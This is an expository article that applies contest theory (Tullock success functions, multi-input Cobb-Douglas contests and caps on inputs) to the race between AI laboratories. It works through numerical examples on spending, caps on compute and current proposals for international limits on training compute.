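# Compute, Researchers, Data and Algorithms as Joint Inputs in Contest Models of the AI Race

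## Contests, decisiveness and the inputs to AI research

A contest model is a mathematical description of a rivalry in which each side spends resources to improve its chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Economists use such models for elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying and patents. In models of the AI race, the rivals are companies or countries trying to build the most capable artificial intelligence, the prize is commercial or strategic leadership, and the spending goes into research.

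Contest theory began with a criticism of how economists measured the harm that monopolies do. According to the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests*, Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that firms use up most of a monopoly's profit competing for it, through patent suits, bribes and lobbying for favourable laws, so the profit should also count as a loss to society. In 1980 he published a formula for this competition that is still the usual starting point.

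### One prize and one kind of effort

Let two rivals spend x1 and x2 on a prize worth v to either of them. A contest success function is the rule that turns their efforts into probabilities of winning. Tullock's rule is

p1 = x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r), or, written as odds, p1/p2 = (x1/x2)^r.

The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, which many economists call its discriminatory power. If one side's effort rises by one percent relative to the other's, its odds of winning rise by r percent. At r = 0, the outcome is random and effort has no effect on it. As r grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win. If one side spends twice as much as the other, its odds are 1.41 to 1 at r = 0.5, 2 to 1 at r = 1 and 4 to 1 at r = 2, which correspond to winning chances of 59, 67 and 80 percent.

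Part of the case for Tullock's formula is a theorem that Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996, which Corchón sets out in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field. The theorem shows that only Tullock's form satisfies five conditions: every contestant who makes an effort has some chance of winning, more effort always improves that chance, the contestants' names are irrelevant, the odds between any two contestants do not depend on a third, and the units in which effort is measured do not matter. Corchón finds the condition about third parties debatable, and gives the example of a three-team football league in which the withdrawal of one team changes the relative chances of the other two.

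The formula also describes a race between laboratories. If each laboratory makes the decisive breakthrough at a random moment, at a constant monthly rate of x^r, the probability that laboratory 1 gets there first is exactly x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r). In 2003, Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe identified conditions under which patent races and innovation tournaments are strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a sign of the model's robustness. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the known derivations of contest functions into four types and find that all four can produce the ratio form.

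How much will the rivals spend? The logarithm of rival 1's odds is r·ln x1 − r·ln x2, from which it follows that a small increase in x1 raises p1 at the rate r·p1·p2/x1. Rival 1 wants to maximise p1·v − x1, so it spends up to the point where one more dollar buys one dollar of expected prize:

r·p1·p2·v / x1 = 1, and therefore x1 = r·p1·p2·v.

Rival 2's condition has the same right-hand side. The two efforts must then be equal, each side wins with probability one half, and

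x1 = x2 = r·v/4.

Total spending is r·v/2. Economists call total spending as a share of the prize the rent dissipation, and here it is simply r/2.

| Decisiveness r | Winning chance of a side that spends double | Spending of each equal rival | Rent dissipation | What each rival keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5% of v | 25% | 37.5% of v |
| 1 | 67% | 25% of v | 50% | 25% of v |
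| 2 | 80% | 50% of v | 100% | nothing |

With a prize of $100 billion and r = 1, each of two rivals spends $25 billion for an even chance of winning. Neither gains by doubling its spending, because another $25 billion would raise its chance only to two thirds, a gain worth about $17 billion. Both would be better off if they agreed to spend $5 billion each, since the odds would still be even, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

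A lemma in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives each of two rivals an average gain of 1/2 − r/4 of the prize for r up to 2, and zero for any higher r. Above r = 2, the formula that sets each rival's spending at r·v/4 no longer holds. A rival that spent that much would lose money on average and would do better to stay out, but if it stayed out, the other could win with almost no effort. Neither therefore has a single best amount to spend, and both must randomise. Total spending also rises with the number of rivals. With n equal contestants and r no higher than 1, each spends r(n − 1)v/n² under Corchón's formula. At r = 1, three contestants together spend two thirds of the prize, and a large field spends nearly all of it.

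### From money to research

The quantity r·v/4 is a sum of money, which a laboratory has to turn into research before it can win anything. It buys computing power, or "compute" (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), hires researchers, collects data, and builds on both its own algorithms and those others have published. Compute is usually the biggest expense. *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the American AI developer Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

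Compute itself has several uses in AI research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work.

A single effort variable obscures differences in how laboratories obtain and keep these inputs. Compute tends to come through large commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share offering documents, puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion. Researchers can leave for a competitor and take a good deal of know-how with them. Algorithms are even easier to pass on. Epoch AI points out that if most spending is exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. So unlike most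 spending on chips, a laboratory's spending on discovering a method may end up helping its rival.

The remedy is to put a production function, a rule that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs, between the spending and the contest. In Lagerlöf's *Hybrid All-Pay and Winner-Pay Contests* (2017), each contestant makes two kinds of investment, which jointly produce a score, and the scores determine who wins. Arbatskaya and Mialon did something similar for several kinds of effort in *Multi-activity contests* (2010). Lagerlöf's method of solving the model is also useful for thinking about AI. It first finds the cheapest mix of inputs for any given score, then asks how high a score is worth paying for. If contestants can buy inputs at fixed prices, competition affects the score they aim for but not the cheapest way to reach it.

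A small example can explain most of the production theory terms used below. Suppose a laboratory's research effort is F = √(C·R), where C is compute and R is the number of researchers. With 400 units of compute and 100 researchers, F is 200.

*Returns to scale* describe how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. With 800 units of compute and 200 researchers, F is 400. Doubling both inputs doubles F to 800, so returns are constant. If F grew by a factor of only 1.74, returns would be decreasing.

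The *output elasticity* of an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by one percent. Raising compute by one percent, from 400 to 404 units, raises F from 200 to about 201, or half a percent, so the output elasticity of compute is 0.5. Doubling compute while the staff stays at 100 raises F to 283. At r = 1, this gives odds of 1.41 to 1 against a rival with the original inputs, compared with 2 to 1 if both inputs were doubled.

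The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how strongly the ratio of two inputs responds to their relative price. Suppose a laboratory runs ten chips per researcher, and the price of a chip then halves relative to a salary. With σ = 1, as in the example above, the cheapest mix moves to twenty chips per researcher and the division of the budget does not change. With σ = 0.5 it moves only to about fourteen, and chips take a smaller share of the budget even though the laboratory has more of them. With σ = 2 it moves to forty, and with σ = 0 it stays at ten whatever the price. Inputs are called complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

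He and colleagues treat x^r in the one-input model as the contestant's production function and call r the elasticity of effort. This is mathematically valid, but r then combines how fast research grows with spending and how strongly the odds of winning depend on research. If doubling the budget yields only 1.74 times the research, and the odds are proportional to research, a side that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of 1.74 to 1, and an observer who looked only at spending would put r at 0.8. Using a separate production function with constant returns avoids this problem, because r then describes the contest alone.

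### Where an AI race departs from the model

The basic model assumes one prize, one winner, no completion date and prices known to everyone. Some of these assumptions do little harm when applied to AI, but others fit it poorly.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expresses a common view when it likens AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest. The phrase combines two separate ideas, that the winner gets the whole prize and that r is so high that the leader is almost sure to win. The first can be true without the second, since a laboratory with a 59 percent chance of winning might still take everything if it won. So far, the AI business does not look much like one in which a single firm gets the whole prize. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, yet Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half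 of 2026.

Sharing the prize changes little by itself. p1 can be read as laboratory 1's share of a divisible market instead of its chance of winning an indivisible one, and *An Introduction to Contests* treats the two readings as interchangeable except in special cases, such as contests over time in which a rival can go bankrupt. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends Tullock's function for market competition because it allows partial rewards. For rivals who care only about average gains, the payoff p·v − x is the same under either reading, so the result r·v/4 still holds.

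A consolation prize does change the result. If winning is worth W and losing is worth L, each rival's average gain is L + p·(W − L) − x, so v in all the formulas above must be W − L. A laboratory that expects $100 billion from winning and $40 billion from coming second behaves as if the prize were $60 billion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a consolation prize by giving every surviving laboratory some enterprise value and the winner an additional three times that value.

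The prize may also depend on the race itself. In one example from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms divide a market according to their technology, and each takes its share of a sum that grows as its own technology improves. For firms that are level, the proportional gain from pushing ahead is β + γ/2, where β is the growth of that sum and γ is the sensitivity of the shares. At β = 0.3 and γ = 1, values used in the paper's plots, the total gain is 0.8, of which rivalry accounts for 0.5. The other 0.3 would exist without any rival, and a pure contest over a fixed prize leaves it out. The firms also risk a disaster that ends everyone's profits. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected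 value for them, which a fixed, positive v cannot represent.

The biggest mismatch between Tullock's formula and the AI race is probably that the formula leaves out when the breakthrough arrives. In the breakthrough reading given earlier, if both laboratories double their rates, the expected wait halves but the odds stay the same, so the formula's result doesn't change. Yet a laboratory may value an early breakthrough for its own sake, and the public may care a great deal about how much time there is for safety work.

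In Gan's model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if each laboratory devotes half its compute to capability research. The odds between two laboratories depend on the number of months between their arrivals, and a one-year lead multiplies the leader's odds by 2.5. Cutting research from half of compute to a quarter delays arrival by only about four months, partly because Gan sets the output elasticity of research compute at 0.5, so that four times the compute only doubles the pace. A laboratory with twice its rival's research compute therefore has odds of about 1.36 to 1. In Tullock's terms, that is a decisiveness of roughly 0.44 for compute, well below the r = 1 common in textbook examples. This figure is not a measurement, because Gan chose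 the sensitivity to arrival dates so that the laboratories in the model would want to put half their compute into research.

Assuming known, constant prices is harmless when a laboratory is a small buyer. If both rivals pay the same price for a single input, the price does not affect their spending. Each still spends r·v/4, so doubling the price of a chip halves the number each buys and leaves the odds unchanged. The result can differ when the cost per unit rises with effort. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives an example in which a fixed share of a large field wins and costs rise with the square of effort. Rent dissipation there grows in proportion to the prize and can exceed 100 percent, whereas in Tullock's contest with two rivals and constant prices it is r/2 however large the prize. AI laboratories are large buyers of chips, and when they bid against each other for a limited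 supply, part of each one's spending raises the price that the others pay.

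## Composite effort as a weighted product of inputs

Arbatskaya and Mialon's *Multi-activity contests* gives an exact solution for contests in which two rivals can each buy as much of every input as they like at fixed prices, which may differ between them. One laboratory might have cheap electricity, for example, and the other cheap engineers. The paper's examples include firms that both lobby for government contracts and improve their efficiency, and academics who polish both the exposition and the content of a paper. The same mathematics applies to a laboratory that buys chips and hires researchers.

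### The model

As in the one-input contest, two rivals compete for a prize v. Rival i buys an amount xik of each input k at a price of cik per unit. Its composite effort is the product of these amounts, each raised to its weight:

Fi = ∏ xik^(a_k), where the weights a_k sum to one.

Composite effort takes the place of x in Tullock's rule, so the odds are p1/p2 = (F1/F2)^r.

Arbatskaya and Mialon use a single set of exponents, α_k, in place of r and a_k. When a rival increases input k by one percent, its odds of winning rise by α_k percent, so α_k = r·a_k. The exponents sum to the decisiveness r, and dividing each exponent by r gives the weights a_k. For example, exponents of 0.9 for compute and 0.6 for researchers give a decisiveness of 1.5 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

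### Where the product comes from

Many formulas could combine compute and researchers into one number. The argument for multiplying them rests on seven axioms, most of which extend to several inputs the conditions that Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, set out for one. In words, they are:

1. Winning chances are never negative and never add up to more than one. A contestant that uses every input has some chance, and a contestant that uses none has no chance. If anyone uses every input, somebody wins.
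2. The odds between two contestants do not depend on what a third one does.
3. A contest between two is the same as a contest among three in which the third does nothing.
4. More of an input never lowers a contestant's chance, and it always raises the chance if both rivals use every input.
5. If both rivals' amounts of one input change by the same factor, their chances stay the same.
6. If each rival lacks at least one input, neither wins.
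7. Only the contestants' inputs matter, and not who they are.

The first three axioms imply that each rival has a score that depends only on its own inputs. The proof compares both rivals with a benchmark, an imaginary third contestant with fixed inputs. The odds of rival 1 against rival 2 equal the odds of rival 1 against the benchmark, multiplied by the odds of the benchmark against rival 2. By Axiom 2, the first factor depends only on rival 1's inputs and the second only on rival 2's. The odds are therefore a ratio of two scores, f1/f2.

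This step requires a third contestant. With only two, Axiom 2 imposes no restriction, and Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, points to known counterexamples to proofs of this type. For a race between two countries, the derivation works only if it makes sense to ask how each would fare against a third entrant.

Axiom 5 forces the Cobb-Douglas form. If both rivals double their compute and the odds do not change, their scores must have grown by the same factor. This must hold whatever inputs each rival started with, so doubling compute must multiply every score by the same constant, whether the laboratory employs ten researchers or ten thousand. Suppose the constant is 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Quadrupling compute means doubling it twice, which multiplies the score by the constant squared, about 2.30. An eightfold increase multiplies it by the constant cubed, about 3.48.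 An increasing function with this property must be a power of compute, here with an exponent of 0.6. The same argument applies to researchers and every other input, so the score is a product of powers.

Axiom 5 also gives both rivals the same exponents, although Arbatskaya and Mialon do not list this as a separate assumption. If doubling compute multiplied one laboratory's score by 1.52 and the other's by 1.32, the odds would change when both did so.

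Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, make the weaker assumption that chances of winning stay the same when all inputs of all contestants grow by a common factor. They find that any production function then qualifies if it is homogeneous (multiplying all inputs by λ multiplies output by λ^μ) and the power μ is the same for everyone. Adding the inputs would be as acceptable as multiplying them, so the case for the product depends on the stronger assumption that chances also stay the same when only one input is rescaled for all contestants.

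### Solving the contest

The solution has three steps. First, find the cheapest way to produce a given amount of composite effort. One percent more of input k raises F by a_k percent and costs one percent of what the rival already spends on that input. The mix is cheapest when the last dollar buys the same increase in F everywhere, so spending on each input must be proportional to its weight. A laboratory with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 puts 60 percent of its budget into compute and 40 percent into researchers at any prices. One unit of composite effort then costs rival i

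ui = ∏ (cik/a_k)^(a_k).

The second step replaces the many inputs with one. Each unit of composite effort costs rival i the same amount, ui, however many units it produces, so rival i chooses Fi to maximise pi·v − ui·Fi. This is Tullock's contest with a single kind of effort, except that the two rivals may have different unit costs.

Third, solve that simpler contest. The one-input condition for the best budget carries over, with ui·Fi as the sum spent:

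ui·Fi = r·p1·p2·v.

The right-hand side is the same for both rivals, so their budgets are equal. The rival with the lower unit cost gets more composite effort for the same money, and F1/F2 = u2/u1. The prices enter the result only through one number, which measures rival 2's overall strength relative to rival 1:

Ω = (u1/u2)^r = ∏ (c1k/c2k)^(r·a_k).

If Ω is below one, rival 1 is the favourite. The rest follows by substitution:

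- Rival 1 wins with probability p1 = 1/(1 + Ω).
- Each rival spends r·a_k·v·Ω/(1 + Ω)² on input k.
- Rent dissipation is 2rΩ/(1 + Ω)².

When the rivals are equally strong, Ω is 1 and dissipation is r/2, as in the one-input contest. This is the highest dissipation possible for a given r, because both rivals spend less as the contest becomes more uneven.

These formulas describe an equilibrium only if neither rival would do better by staying out. At r = 1 or less, both always make a profit. For r between 1 and 2, Arbatskaya and Mialon show that Ω must lie between r − 1 and 1/(r − 1). Equivalently, the favourite's chance of winning can be at most 1/r. This limit is two thirds at r = 1.5 and falls to one half at r = 2, where the rivals must be equal. If the formulas give the favourite a higher chance than the limit, the weaker rival would lose money by spending the amount they prescribe, and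 the contest has no equilibrium in which each side chooses one definite amount.

### An example with compute and researchers

Take r = 1, a prize of $100 billion, and weights of 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for researchers. Both rivals pay the same for researchers, but rival 2 pays twice as much for compute. Then

Ω = (1/2)^0.6 = 0.66, and p1 = 1/1.66 = 0.60.

Each rival spends about $23.9 billion, with $14.4 billion going to compute and $9.6 billion to researchers. Dissipation is 0.48. Rival 2 gets as many researchers as rival 1 but half the compute, and it wins 40 percent of the prize on average.

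Rival 2 pays 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as much as rival 1 per unit of composite effort. It would pay 1.6 times as much if it used rival 1's mix of inputs, but it lowers its cost by using fewer chips per researcher.

To raise its chance of winning from 40 to 50 percent, rival 2 would have to increase its budget to 1.52 times its present level, an extra $12.3 billion or so. It does not do this because the higher chance is worth only about $10.3 billion.

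The same price gap has larger effects in a more decisive contest. The weights in the next table are still 0.6 and 0.4, and the sums are in billions of dollars.

| Decisiveness r | Ω | Rival 1's chance | Spending of each rival | Rent dissipation | Rival 1 keeps on average | Rival 2 keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 55% | 12.4 | 25% | 42.8 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 60% | 23.9 | 48% | 36.3 | 15.8 |
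| 1.5 | 0.54 | 65% | 34.1 | 68% | 31.0 | 0.8 |

Rival 1 wins more often as r rises but keeps less, because both sides spend more. At r = 1.5, rival 2 barely breaks even. Beyond about 1.53, it would make a loss, and the formulas no longer apply.

The weight of 0.6 is an illustration. In this model, an input's share of the research budget equals its weight, so 0.6 is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that compute accounts for more than half of spending at three AI developers. That finding doesn't give a direct estimate of the weight, because the companies' totals include marketing and other non-research costs.

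### Equal budgets at unequal prices

Surprisingly, the two rivals in the solution spend the same amount as each other on each input, even if one pays far more per unit. The rival with cheap compute does not specialise in compute, and the rival with expensive compute does not give up on it and shift its money to researchers.

This is because one percent more composite effort adds the same r·p1·p2 percentage points to either rival's chance of winning, whichever is the favourite. In the example that is 0.24 points, worth $0.24 billion. The increase costs a rival one percent of its own budget, so each stops increasing its budget at about $24 billion. With equal weights, equal budgets mean equal spending on each input.

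Price differences therefore affect how much of each input a laboratory gets, not how much it spends. In the example, the laboratory with more chips is the favourite, but both laboratories' accounts show identical figures, so someone who compared only the accounts might conclude that the race was even.

A price advantage in one input can also offset a disadvantage in another. If rival 2 pays twice as much as rival 1 for compute, it can restore even odds by hiring researchers more cheaply. The discount has to be steep because researchers have a smaller weight than compute. Rival 1 would have to pay 2^1.5, or 2.83, times as much per researcher. If rival 2 paid half as much per researcher, its chance of winning would be only 47 percent.

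The equal-spending result still holds if one rival gets more research out of the same inputs, which improves its odds of winning but leaves the two budgets equal. Budgets do differ when the rivals value the prize differently. If the prize is worth v1 to one and v2 to the other, the same derivation gives budgets in the ratio v1/v2, so a laboratory that expects twice the profit from winning spends twice as much. If the input weights differed between rivals, they would also no longer spend the same amount on each input, and a laboratory that cannot raise enough capital may have to spend less than it would like. Unequal chip prices could explain some of Anthropic's gap in compute with OpenAI, but differences in expected profit and access to capital are at least as likely to explain it.

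### More inputs make a more decisive contest

The contest's decisiveness, r, is the sum of the exponents r·a_k, so each input the rivals compete in adds its own exponent to r. Arbatskaya and Mialon show that each additional input raises rent dissipation among equal rivals.

Suppose two equal laboratories at first compete only in compute, with an exponent of 0.6, because they have the same number of researchers and the same data. The equal inputs cancel out of F1/F2, so decisiveness is 0.6 and each laboratory spends 15 percent of the prize. If they also bid for researchers, with an exponent of 0.4, decisiveness rises to 1 and each spends 25 percent. If they then compete for data as well, with an exponent of 0.3, decisiveness reaches 1.3 and each spends 32.5 percent.

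In this example, each rival spends 15 percent of the prize on compute whether or not they also compete in researchers and data, so spending on those inputs adds to the total. With enough inputs, total spending can equal the prize. For instance, four inputs with an exponent of 0.5 each bring r to 2, and two equal rivals then spend the whole prize between them.

A longer list of inputs does not always mean a fiercer race. If an analyst splits compute into chips and electricity, the exponent of 0.6 has to be divided between them, perhaps as 0.4 and 0.2, and r does not change. The value of r increases when the rivals start to compete in something that used to be equal for both. This can happen when a resource that everyone could use for free becomes private, or when laboratories that recruited from separate pools begin to hire from the same one.

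Greater decisiveness also doesn't necessarily make the race more lopsided. If rival 2 pays twice rival 1's price for compute and the same price for researchers, its chance of winning is 40 percent whether or not the two compete in researchers, because the new input multiplies Ω by one. If it pays double for researchers too, its chance falls to a third. Adding an input in which one rival is far stronger can reduce total spending, since neither side has much reason to spend heavily in a one-sided contest. This makes the effects of a cap on one input hard to predict.

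### Is a missing input fatal?

Because the model multiplies inputs together, a laboratory with the world's best researchers but no compute has zero composite effort and is certain to lose to any rival that has some of every input. Hausken (2021), in *Axiomatizing Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, points out that this follows from Arbatskaya and Mialon's Axiom 5, since compute raised to a power shrinks to zero as compute does, which makes the whole product zero. Their first axiom is weaker and denies a chance of winning only to contestants that have no inputs at all.

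Kjell Hausken, an economist at the University of Stavanger, is the main critic of the assumption that contestants need every input. In *Additive multi-effort contests* (2020), he accepts that some contests, such as those for promotion, may require every kind of effort. But this requirement may become less realistic as the number of inputs grows. A presidential campaign, for example, can win without negative advertising or door-to-door canvassing. Hausken instead adds the inputs, so that a contestant with only one of them still has a chance.

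The weighted product implies that a laboratory with none of any one input is certain to lose. This is about right for broad inputs. A laboratory can't train a frontier model without compute or data, and it needs at least a few researchers until software can do all of their work. The implication would be wrong for a narrow input, such as one brand of chip or one newspaper's archive, because a laboratory can replace either with something similar. The formula therefore suits a short list of broad inputs better than a long list of narrow ones. If the inputs are simply added and each has constant returns, Hausken (2020), in *Additive multi-effort contests with multiple investment opportunities*, finds that each contestant does best to use only the input with the lowest cost per unit of impact. This doesn't match the behavior of laboratories, which pay for both chips and researchers.

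In practice, a laboratory is more likely to be short of an input than to have none, and the formula may then overstate its chance of winning. Suppose two laboratories have the same compute, and researchers have a weight of 0.4. At r = 1, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's researchers has a 28 percent chance of winning. With a hundredth, it has 14 percent, and with a thousandth, 6 percent. Five people would thus have a 6 percent chance against five thousand if they had an equally large data centre. Five people may not be able to make good use of that much compute. If the two inputs are harder to substitute than Cobb-Douglas assumes, their true chance is lower.

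Axioms 1 and 3 treat a contestant that spends nothing like an absent one. But a laboratory that stopped all research tomorrow would still have its existing models, and a new entrant can start from methods that others have published. Economists call this kind of advantage a headstart. Yu derives a success function that allows for headstarts by replacing the homogeneity axiom with a weaker one, which restricts only the part of a contestant's influence that comes from its effort. The score becomes b + a·x^r, where b is the headstart.

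A headstart lowers spending. With r = 1 and equal rivals that share the same headstart, each spends v/4, a quarter of the prize, minus what the headstart would have cost to buy. With a prize of $100 billion and a headstart worth $5 billion, each spends $20 billion instead of $25 billion. If one rival then stopped spending and the other did not react, the one that stopped would still have a one-in-six chance of winning, compared with no chance under the product form.

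### Does scale never matter?

Arbatskaya and Mialon explain Axiom 5 as requiring that the chance of winning not depend on whether effort is measured in hours or minutes. The axiom requires more than this uncontroversial condition, and Hausken (2016), in *Axiomatization of Group Contest Success Functions*, rightly calls it a strong form of homogeneity.

An additive score can be written as C + R, where C is compute and R is researchers. If rival 1 has 4 units of compute and 1 of researchers, and rival 2 has 1 and 4, both score 5 and the odds are even. Measuring compute in units half as large doubles the compute figures to 8 and 2, but each unit then counts for half as much, so the score becomes C/2 + R and both rivals still score 5. An additive score therefore also gives the same odds when units change, such as from hours to minutes, as long as the coefficient changes with the unit.

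They fail a test in which both rivals actually double their compute. The scores become 9 and 6, and the odds move to 1.5 to 1 in favour of the rival with more compute. Under Cobb-Douglas with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 1.32 to 1 both before and after the doubling. Axiom 5 is therefore a factual claim about research, namely that when chips become cheaper for everyone, a laboratory rich in compute and a laboratory rich in researchers benefit to the same degree. The laboratory rich in compute would gain ground if compute and researchers were close substitutes, while the one rich in researchers would gain ground if they were strong complements, because it had lacked compute.

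The claim that both rivals have the same weights is also doubtful. Rai and Sarin distinguish two kinds of contest. In some, such as grant competitions, an administrator decides how to combine the contestants' inputs. In others, such as wars and elections, each side has its own technology, and an AI race is of this kind. One laboratory may have built its research around very large experiments and another around theory and small tests. If rival 1's weights are 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for researchers, rival 2's are the reverse, and both double their compute, the odds at r = 1 shift by 15 percent in rival 1's favour. Axiom 7 excludes a simpler kind of difference, in which one laboratory gets more out of every input alike. Dropping the axiom does little harm. In the example with expensive compute, rival 2 could then offset its disadvantage by producing 52 percent more research than rival 1 from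 the same inputs.

Even if one gives up on rescaling inputs one at a time, the model assumes that only ratios matter, so doubling every input on both sides changes nothing. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, compare this with the logit form, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts. With a logit, a lead of 2 units to 1 gives the same odds as a lead of 101 to 100. In the ratio form at r = 1, the first lead gives odds of 2 to 1 and the second gives odds of 1.01 to 1. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of functions between these two. For AI the ratio form seems the better starting point, since one extra data centre surely matters less to laboratories that already have a hundred each.

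Jia and colleagues also describe a contest that nobody may win. It has a constant in the denominator, which acts as a third contestant, nature, whose effort is fixed. In an AI race, nature would win if no laboratory reached the breakthrough before a deadline. If nature and two laboratories each have a score of 1, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If both laboratories double their scores, each has a 40 percent chance, and the chance that nobody succeeds falls to 20 percent. The odds between the two laboratories are still even, but scale affects whether anyone wins, so a laboratory has a reason to spend more even if its rival is sure to match it.

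## What happens when one input is capped or banned

Suppose a treaty limits two laboratories to the same small amount of compute. In *Multi-activity contests*, Arbatskaya and Mialon model a ban as such a limit, set just above zero, because composite effort is a product of the inputs and would be zero for a laboratory with no compute. The laboratories then compete only in the remaining inputs.

Limiting compute removes its exponent from r, which lowers spending. It also removes any advantage that one side had in compute. Spending tends to rise if this makes the contest more even, and falls further if it makes the contest less even.

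In the example above, r is 1, the prize is $100 billion, and the weights are 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for researchers. A ban on compute lowers r to 0.4. For equal rivals, rent dissipation falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Each rival saves the $15 billion it would have spent on compute, still spends $10 billion on researchers, and still has an even chance of winning.

The next table adds cases in which rival 2 pays more for compute. Both rivals pay the same for researchers, and the permitted compute costs almost nothing. All sums are in billions of dollars.

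| Case | Rival 1 keeps on average | Rival 2 keeps on average | Total spending | Each rival's spending on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, same compute price | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| No ban, rival 2 pays double | 36.3 | 15.8 | 47.9 | 9.6 |
| No ban, rival 2 pays 5 times as much | 52.5 | 7.6 | 39.9 | 8.0 |
| No ban, rival 2 pays 31 times as much | 78.7 | 1.3 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| Ban, at any compute price | 40.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

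### When a ban helps both rivals

Under Arbatskaya and Mialon's Proposition 3, a ban lowers total spending as long as neither rival is far stronger than the other in the banned input. In the example, the ban lowers total spending unless the rivals' compute prices differ by a factor of more than about 31. At that threshold, rival 1 would win 89 percent of the time without a ban and neither side would spend much, so a ban would make the contest even but leave total spending unchanged. If the rivals also pay different prices for researchers, the threshold changes, but a ban always lowers total spending when compute prices differ by a factor of less than about 4.6.

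Under Proposition 4, a ban raises spending on the remaining inputs only if it makes the contest more even. When rival 2 pays double for compute, a ban raises each side's spending on researchers from $9.6 billion to $10 billion. Spending on researchers falls if compute was keeping the contest even. Suppose rival 1 pays half as much as rival 2 for compute but 2.83 times as much per researcher, so that the odds are level. A ban on compute then lowers rival 1's chance of winning to 40 percent, and each side's spending on researchers falls from $10 billion to $9.6 billion. Rival 1 still gains from the ban because it no longer buys $15 billion of compute.

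Under Proposition 5, each rival prefers a ban unless its own advantage in the banned input is too large. A leader that pays half its rival's price for compute keeps $36.3 billion without a ban and $40 billion with one. The ban lowers its chance of winning by ten percentage points, a loss worth about $10 billion, but saves it about $14 billion. If the rival's price is more than about 2.5 times the leader's, the loss exceeds the saving and the leader prefers no ban.

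Even when both laboratories gain from a limit, each has a reason to cheat. Suppose they are equal and the limit allows each $1 billion of compute. One percent more compute would cost a laboratory $10 million and raise its chance of winning by 0.15 percentage points, worth $150 million. More generally, Proposition 6 shows that equal rivals profit from breaking the agreement whenever the permitted compute costs less than 0.15v, here $15 billion. Each would spend that amount without a limit, so each would want to break any limit that binds.

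Each side has a strong incentive to cheat. If both obey the $1 billion limit, each keeps $39 billion on average. If one secretly spends $9.7 billion on compute and hires nobody extra, its chance of winning rises to about 80 percent, and it keeps about $60 billion while its rival keeps about $9 billion. If both cheat and expect the other to do so, they return to the unrestricted contest, in which each keeps $25 billion. Cheating is more attractive under a stricter limit because the first extra dollar of compute adds $15 to the expected prize at a limit of $1 billion, but only $3 at a limit of $5 billion.

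### What current proposals would limit

In the model, the case for limiting compute is that it saves both sides money and need not leave either worse off. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ in how closely they match the limit that produces this result.

Most proposed international agreements limit the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found strict limits in four. The lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP, is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "Compute Pause Button", sets the limit at 10^25, and the other two proposals set it at 10^27.

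A limit of 10^27 operations would probably change little now. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of its recent frontier models took no more than 10^26. A limit of 10^24 would bind, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount.

A strict limit on the size of single runs still lets laboratories compete with much of their compute, because final training runs use only a small part of research compute, at least at OpenAI. If nothing else restrained it, a laboratory could still use more compute than its rival on experiments that each stay below the limit. The exponent on compute would then be smaller but still above zero.

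*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research compute directly. Under the plan, a company could use at most 15 percent of its compute to improve AI capabilities, compared with 64 percent in the paper's example of an unrestricted company. The rest could go to serving customers, safety research and similar uses.

However, a percentage cap is not a common limit in Arbatskaya and Mialon's sense, because a company with twice the chips may use twice as many for research. Companies can therefore still get ahead by buying more chips. Over the long run, the cap resembles a higher price of research compute for everyone. In the model, such a price rise slows research but does not change the odds or the budgets, so the companies would not save the $15 billion each.

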